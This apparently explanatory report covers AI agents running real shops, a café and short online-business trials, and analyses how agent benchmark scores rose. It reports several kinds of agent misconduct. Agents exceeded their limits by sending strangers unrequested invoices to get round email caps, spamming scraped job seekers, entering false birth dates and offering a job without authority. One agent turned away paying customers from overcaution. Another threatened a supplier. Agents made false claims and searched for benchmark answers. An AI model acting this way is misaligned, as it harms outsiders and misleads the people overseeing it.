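| Seven agents with $300 each | Up to 72 hours in 2026 | Stopped two of the runs | No revenue |

### A shop whose customers ask for discounts

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office chat. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesalers it e-mailed. The main difference from Vending-Bench was therefore the real customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees.

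The agent handled the routine work. It reordered goods when they ran low, and when someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying many cubes to sell for less than the agent had paid.

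Customers also talked the agent into handing out discount codes and giving away a tungsten cube. One customer questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who by that customer's estimate made up 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Agents in YC-Bench similarly wrote down sensible rules and then ignored them.

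The first Vending-Bench could not have revealed that the agent gives discounts too easily, because its customers cannot ask for anything. Anthropic suspects that training models as helpful assistants makes them grant requests too readily.

The agent also had an episode much like the derailed runs in Vending-Bench. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed its contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it became alarmed and tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security staff.

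Once the agent realised that it was 1 April, it made notes of a meeting with security that never took place. It then told employees that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal work. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. The company had misled the agent about a few things, such as whether it was talking to customers by e-mail or chat, but nobody has shown that this caused the episode.

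### Procedures helped more than a boss

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a better-run business. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The business now rarely had a losing week, but it still could not reliably make a profit even on its most popular goods.

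One of Anthropic's most effective changes was to instruct the agent to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. In the first phase, it had tended to quote low prices and optimistic delivery dates. After the change, it quoted higher prices and longer but more realistic waiting times. Checking the facts before moving on had also helped MUSE, the harness tested on TheAgentCompany.

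Supervision by another agent worked less well. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, which needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many lenient requests as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop an item's full price. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

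MUSE's reviewer mostly checked facts, whereas Seymour Cash had to judge when to be generous, which the shopkeeper was bad at. A third agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful than Seymour Cash, perhaps because it let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drinks.

Anthropic made many of these changes together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Some of it came from changes outside the agents: employees grew tired of pressing for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made it easier to profit from tungsten cubes.

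People also still approved purchases, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble. In one case, both the shopkeeper and its chief executive were ready to agree months in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In another, the shopkeeper offered the person who reported thefts a job as a security guard. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the $10 an hour it offered was well below California's minimum wage.

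Anthropic's staff eventually lost interest in tricking the agent, so the company handed control to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. The reporters tested the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom and, according to Anthropic, found creative ways to get free goods. Because they were trying to break the system, their success is weak evidence of how it would do with ordinary customers. But a real shop cannot choose its customers, and people would soon hear if it could be talked into giving goods away.

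### A café and a shop with human staff

Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Human baristas make the coffee and serve customers, and Mona does almost everything else. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself.

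The agent was good at setting up the business. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it also advertised jobs within days of receiving the lease, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days, but almost a third of that came from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to name a pastry after itself for three months.

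The coffee shop's boom did not last. In about two months, the agent, Mona, spent around $15,000 with suppliers and made $9,000 in sales. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (June 2026) reported that Mona had 18,486 kronor left of the 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) it started with.

That 94% loss makes the trading look worse than it was. It was counted from March, a month before the café opened, and PBS reported in May that much of the early spending was on one-time costs. The agent's first tasks included meeting a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. If the agent paid this from its own budget, the deposit would account for almost half the loss. The café also paid its suppliers more than it received from customers, which is a worse sign because it leaves nothing for wages or rent.

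The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. It ordered too much bread on some days, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgets old orders once they drop out of its context window.

Forgetting could explain repeated orders, but not all of the strange ones. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. A better memory would not have prevented the tomato order. The egg order may be partly due to a lack of information, since a human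 manager would see that the kitchen has no stove.

Andon Labs later switched the agent to GPT-5.5, but the café was still not making money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, model fees were at least as high as the café's revenue. Better ordering would reduce waste, but it could not make a café with so few customers profitable. It is also hard to judge the new model by sales, because the season changed and the novelty of an AI-run café may have worn off.

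Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, which it opened in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. The agent in charge, Luna, hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. It also reports that in each of the company's businesses, a lead agent delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to sub-agents. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that by September the shop was losing money but its staff were content. The guaranteed pay may partly explain why they were content.

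### The winner that sold nothing

Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) covers more businesses in less time than a test with a single café, which takes months to judge. Andon Labs had three models each start five small online businesses, with $1,000 per business. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes agents that thought up their own products and built their own websites. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a payment service and e-mail. The agents could not send unsolicited offers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot. The rules also banned human help, although Faisal mentions some tasks that two of the models passed to a person.

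Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and loss of every business. In this table, spending is revenue plus losses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total spending | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130, $311 |

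Astra came first because it spent the least. All 15 businesses ended with less than the $1,000 they started with. One of Fable's businesses, which sold same-day funeral programmes, had both the highest revenue ($338) and the largest loss ($503).

Ranking businesses by profit after three days favours inaction. A business has to pay for advertising before it has any customers, and 77 hours leave little time to learn which adverts work or to win repeat orders. Profit at that point also doesn't show whether an agent that stopped buying adverts was right to expect a loss or gave up too early.

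Astra seems to have given up too early. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thinks Astra's preference for doing nothing came more from pessimism than from data. Astra also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly, and it refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses.

Fable came closer to a working business than its second place suggests. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its adverts into purchases, compared with about 4% for typical adverts run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 instead of $698, and the average loss would have been about $14, before any cost of fulfilling the extra orders. Even with that cost, Fable would probably have come first.

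Five businesses per model are too few for a firm ranking. Astra's lead over Fable is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be luck, whereas its lead over Neon is about three. The losses don't include the cost of running the models.

Neon was the most independent of the three but the least scrupulous. It twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it did not yet have.

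### Seven agents and eleven visitors

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a smaller trial with fewer rules. Seven agents, each using a different model, each received $300, a computer and a bank account, and were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Together they spent about $360 of their starting money and $2,800 in model fees. Their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself.

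Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and the one using Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Sleeping makes sense when an agent is waiting for replies and has nothing else to do, but it is a poor way to find customers. Here too, though, an agent that slept the whole time would have kept all its starting money.

The agents failed mainly at attracting visitors. Only 11 real people visited their sites, so the lack of sales is weak evidence about their products. Even if each visitor had a 4% chance of buying something, there would be no sales about 64% of the time (0.96 to the power of 11).

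In an earlier 24-hour trial, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same difficulty with a finished product. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs' account of the trial, reports that the model took over a live iPhone app with 61 users. It made several sensible changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no new revenue, and the trial lost $447. The same model averaged more than $9,600 in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, where customers come to the machine without advertising.

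Some of the more active agents in the seven-model trial did real harm. After e-mail services limited its messages, Qwen 3.8 found that the payment company Stripe would e-mail invoices for it. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. In its reasoning, it described this as "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of job seekers from a public forum and offered to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained of getting about three e-mails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

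The victims of such behaviour here were people who had not agreed to take part, rather than other language models as in the Vending-Bench Arena. Willison objects to the Stockholm café on similar grounds, because the agent's mistakes also affect outsiders.

### Losses without a comparison

None of these trials had a person run the same business with the same money. Many new businesses lose money at first even with experienced owners, and few could make a profit within 77 hours, so the losses do not show that the agents did worse than people would have. The advertising figures from MMM-Bench are the closest to a human comparison, but they compare Fable's adverts with typical adverts for other products. Giving human entrepreneurs $1,000 each under the same rules would be a much better test.

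The customers were often unusual too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, all in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. People who work there may be more willing than others to buy from an agent, and they are more likely to try to trick it.

Andon Labs also has a stake in how people see these experiments. Its main business is testing models for leading AI companies before release, according to *What happens when AI runs a store*, from the news site Sources. Entertaining failures bring attention to its tests, so the best-known stories may not be typical of how agents usually behave.

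Some mistakes, however, are clear without comparing the agent to a human shopkeeper. During the first office trial, the agent told customers to send their payments to an account that it had made up. Agreeing to the onion contract was also a mistake. That request came up only because an Anthropic employee thought of asking, and the designers of a simulation are unlikely to include a similar test of agricultural law.

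## How fast the scores rose

The best published score on TheAgentCompany rose from 24% of tasks completed in December 2024 to 41% in October 2025. On Vending-Bench 2, the record balance tripled in the year to November 2026. Whether either rise counts as slow depends partly on the scale. Some of the gains came from better harnesses rather than better models.

### TheAgentCompany's short record

Xu and colleagues published the first two scores in the table, and Yang and colleagues list the other two.

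| Date | Model and harness | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands | 24.0% | 34.4% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenHands | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands-Versa | 33.1% | 43.2% |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MUSE | 41.1% | 51.8% |

The scores in both columns rose by about 17 percentage points in ten months, or 1.7 points a month. Full completion started lower, so its relative gain was larger (71%, compared with 51% for the partial score). The share of tasks that the best agent failed fell from 76% to 59%, so the same improvement can be reported as 71% more completed tasks or 23% fewer failures.

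The agents also got further on the tasks they failed, which the full-completion rate doesn't measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points on those tasks. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4 earned 30% and MUSE 36%.

Better harnesses account for a good part of the rise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 46 of the 175 tasks in OpenHands and 54 in OpenHands-Versa, a modified version. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 58 in OpenHands-Versa. The new harness added eight tasks and the new model four, although a difference of a few tasks could be luck. MUSE then reached 72 with a smaller, cheaper model, helped by its reviewer and stored lessons. This series tracks the best published combination of model and harness, so it is a poor guide to how fast the models themselves were improving.

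Few scores for the full benchmark have been published since October 2025. The models in the table are now several generations old, and their successors have done much better on other office tests, so the lack of scores is not evidence that progress stopped. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason for the shortage. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of $4.20 per task, one pass through all 175 tasks costs about $740, less than a single run of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Astra.

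Later scores might also be hard to compare with the old ones. The UK government's public collection of AI tests includes a version of Xu and colleagues' benchmark, and its maintainers found faults in many of the original graders. Some reject correct answers over small differences in formatting, and others require results that weren't part of the task. The maintainers therefore added an improved scoring mode. An agent could score higher in that mode without doing better work.

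Yang and colleagues ran into similar problems, including ambiguous task descriptions and graders that rejected reasonable solutions. Such faults matter more as agents improve. When an agent fails three-quarters of the tasks, most of the failures are probably its own fault. But if faulty graders rejected all correct work on 10% of the tasks, they would cause half the failures of an agent that scored 80%. The score would then rise more and more slowly as it approached 90%, even if the agent kept improving at the same rate.

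### The break between the two Vending-Benches

When the first Vending-Bench came out in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with an average net worth of $2,218. Its worst run sold nothing and ended with $476, and on average its runs made their last sale on day 102. Andon Labs replaced the test with a new version that November and now lists the original as deprecated. Dollar scores from the two versions are not comparable.

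Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with less than its starting money, whereas by September 2026 every run behind the ten highest averages on Vending-Bench 2 had ended with at least about $2,100. This comparison is rough, and the agents also had better tools and clearer instructions by then, so better models don't explain all of the improvement. Still, the higher minimum is better evidence of improved reliability than a higher average, because an agent can raise its average by bargaining harder in runs that were already going well.

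Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench 2 to measure long-term coherence, but the leaderboard leaves out worst runs and the day sales stopped. As a result, Andon Labs's records of agents' profits go back further than its records of their reliability.

### Steady dollars or steady doubling?

The Vending-Bench 2 record rose in uneven steps.

| Date | Model | Average final balance | Gain over previous record |
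|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | – |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $2,540 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $2,919 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $245 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $4,333 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $969 |

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported Opus 5's balance on 3 August, and 新智元 reported Gemini 4 Carbon's in mid-November. Opus 5 beat the previous record by much less than the uncertainty in its own average. GPT-6 Astra contributed 39% of the year's gain, so scores would have appeared to plateau on a chart that ended in August.

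In September, Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record-holders' scores by release date. The line rises by $822 a month and has an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. This close fit is less impressive than it would be for ordinary data, because records can only go up and a straight line fits almost any steadily rising series fairly well.

The same scores can also suggest exponential growth. From November 2025 to September 2026, the record rose from $5,478 to $15,515, a factor of 2.83 in ten months:

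doubling time = 10 months × ln(2) ÷ ln(2.83) ≈ 6.7 months

That is about $1,000 a month. Andon Labs' figure is lower because it comes from a line fitted to all the points, and such a line need not pass through the first and last.

Adding one more record, Gemini 4 Carbon's balance in November, changes the doubling time noticeably, to 7.6 months. That figure counts to the model's general release on 10 November. Google had announced the model almost two weeks earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*), and counting to the announcement gives about 7.1 months.

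Linear and exponential growth look similar at first. At a steady $822 a month, doubling from $5,478 takes just under seven months, but the next doubling takes more than 13. With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time.

Ten months of scores fit a steady dollar increase slightly better than steady doubling, but they don't rule out doubling. A straight line from the first record to GPT-6 Astra's would have reached about $10,500 in April 2026, halfway through the period, and an exponential curve would have reached about $9,200. The actual record that spring was $10,937, which is closer to the line. But the line and the curve differ by only about $1,300 at that point, and the ± figure for the record is $1,181.

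Forecasts depend heavily on which growth pattern is assumed. If the record rose by $822 a month, it would take almost five years to get from Gemini 4 Carbon's balance to the $63,000 that Epoch AI cites for a strong human strategy. If it kept doubling every 7.6 months, it would take about 15 months. Both forecasts are very uncertain, because the $63,000 is a rough calculation and neither pattern is guaranteed to continue.

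Andon Labs' own forecast for Chinese models shows how sensitive such projections are to the starting gap. The best Chinese models gained $1,047 a month, compared with $822 for Western ones, and lagged by about 111 days. Andon Labs projects that they will catch up in October 2027. At the Western rate, a 111-day lag is equivalent to about $3,000, which would take about 13 months to close. But the best Chinese model in September's top ten, GLM-5.2, had $8,314, about $7,200 less than GPT-6 Astra. Closing that gap at the same rates would take 32 months.

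### Why the scale changes the impression

The Vending-Bench 2 record rose from 9% to 26% of the estimated $63,000 in a year, or about 1.5 percentage points a month, slightly slower than TheAgentCompany's 1.7. The tripled balance looks much less dramatic on this scale because the estimate serves as a maximum far above the record, while the dollar score has no maximum.

A percentage score can also speed up and slow down while the underlying ability grows steadily. Suppose every task on a test takes a person four hours, and an agent has a constant risk of failure for each hour of human work. If the length of task it completes half the time keeps doubling, its score changes like this:

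| Task length with 50% success | Score on four-hour tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6% | – |
| 2 hours | 25% | 19 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 25 |
| 8 hours | 71% | 21 |
| 16 hours | 84% | 13 |
| 32 hours | 92% | 8 |

Each row represents the same improvement in task length, but the gain in the score ranges from 8 to 25 points. Before the first row, the agent could have doubled its task length several times while scoring close to zero. Real agents do not have a constant risk of failure, and real tests mix long and short tasks, which spreads the rise over a longer period. Still, agents can be improving rapidly even when their scores barely rise, whether those scores are low or high.

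Scores measured in money may not rise in proportion to an agent's skill. A vending machine has a limited number of customers, so once an agent keeps it full and buys at good prices, there is less left to gain. But a bargaining trick could add thousands of dollars at once.

Doubling times are also misleading when a score starts near zero. Andon Labs reports that Grok 4.3 finished with $35, Grok 4.5 with $3,887, Grok 4.6 with $9,047 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. The final balance grew 300-fold from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7, or more than eight doublings, mostly because Grok 4.3 had lost nearly all its money. In dollars, the best Grok score rose by about $930 a month, close to the overall trend.

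In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold in a year. The Vending-Bench 2 record only tripled in that time. If it had also grown tenfold, it would have reached about $55,000, close to the estimated limit for a strong human player.

The comparison shows that scores on a business simulation can rise much more slowly than METR's measure over the same year. It does not show that agents improved three times as fast at software as at business, because nobody knows how many dollars a doubling in task length should be worth on Vending-Bench 2, or whether the relationship is even roughly constant. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while a vending business depends on suppliers who cheat and bargain.

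### What distorts the series

Changing the harness can raise a score by more than a year of progress does. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to its developer's models. This 37-point difference is more than twice the total rise on TheAgentCompany. A record score set in a new harness is therefore hard to compare with the score of an older model that was never tested in it.

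Scores also depend on the models' settings. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026) found that setting models to reason more lowered their accuracy in most of the runs it compared. It also found agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Newer models have had more opportunity to learn about an old test, which could inflate later scores. In the only clear example on Vending-Bench 2, however, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details of the original paper and still ranked only twelfth.

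Testing each model with only a few runs tends to inflate records, because the record is the highest average, and a high average is partly luck. Suppose five models would each average $10,000 over many runs, but the average of a few runs has a standard error of $1,000. The highest of the five scores will then be about $11,200 on average, even though the models are equally good. A lucky high score is more likely when there are more models, and the leaderboard had 63 by September 2026, so later records may be somewhat more inflated than early ones. Luck could easily explain Opus 5's lead of $245 over Opus 4.7, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise from $5,478 to more than $15,000.

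More runs would reduce the problem, but 20 runs with GPT-6 Astra would cost more than $16,000. GPT-6 Sol earned almost as much for about an eighth of the price. A chart of record balances doesn't show this kind of progress, though a business would care about it.

A line through the record scores also leaves out every new model that did not set a record. Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, averaged $5,422, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had earned in November 2025. By the autumn, Anthropic's best balance was only $245 higher than Opus 4.7's in the spring, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both finished below it. A company that switched to each new Claude model on release would have seen almost no progress on this test after the spring, while the overall record rose by half.

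Dropping old tests makes progress look slower than it is. Designers usually replace a test with a harder one, on which scores start low, so someone who follows only the latest benchmark will keep reading that agents fail most of the tasks. On τ-bench, for example, scores on the older tasks have reached about 85%, but agents started at about 25% on the banking tasks that Sierra added in 2026.

### When "slow" is accurate

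The word "slow" best describes early progress on TheAgentCompany in its original harness. Between the first paper and the 2025 version, the number of tasks completed by the best agent rose by only 11, and a newer release of OpenHands may explain part of that gain. An employer waiting for an agent to take over routine office work would have noticed little difference.

"Slow" fits the whole period to October 2025 less well. A rise from 24% to 41% in ten months is substantial, although the best agent still failed most of the tasks at the end of it. Much of the talk of slow progress in those years seems to confuse low scores with slow improvement. The low scores showed how far the agents had to go, but a single score can't show how fast they were improving. Since October 2025, TheAgentCompany has had too few results to call progress on it slow or fast.

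The record balance on Vending-Bench 2 tripled in a year, which is slow only compared with faster growth, such as METR's tenfold increase. Anthropic's models did improve slowly after the spring of 2026. Reliability probably improved a good deal as well, since the leading models stopped having runs that collapsed completely. Andon Labs has not published the worst run of each record-holder, so it is unknown how quickly reliability improved.
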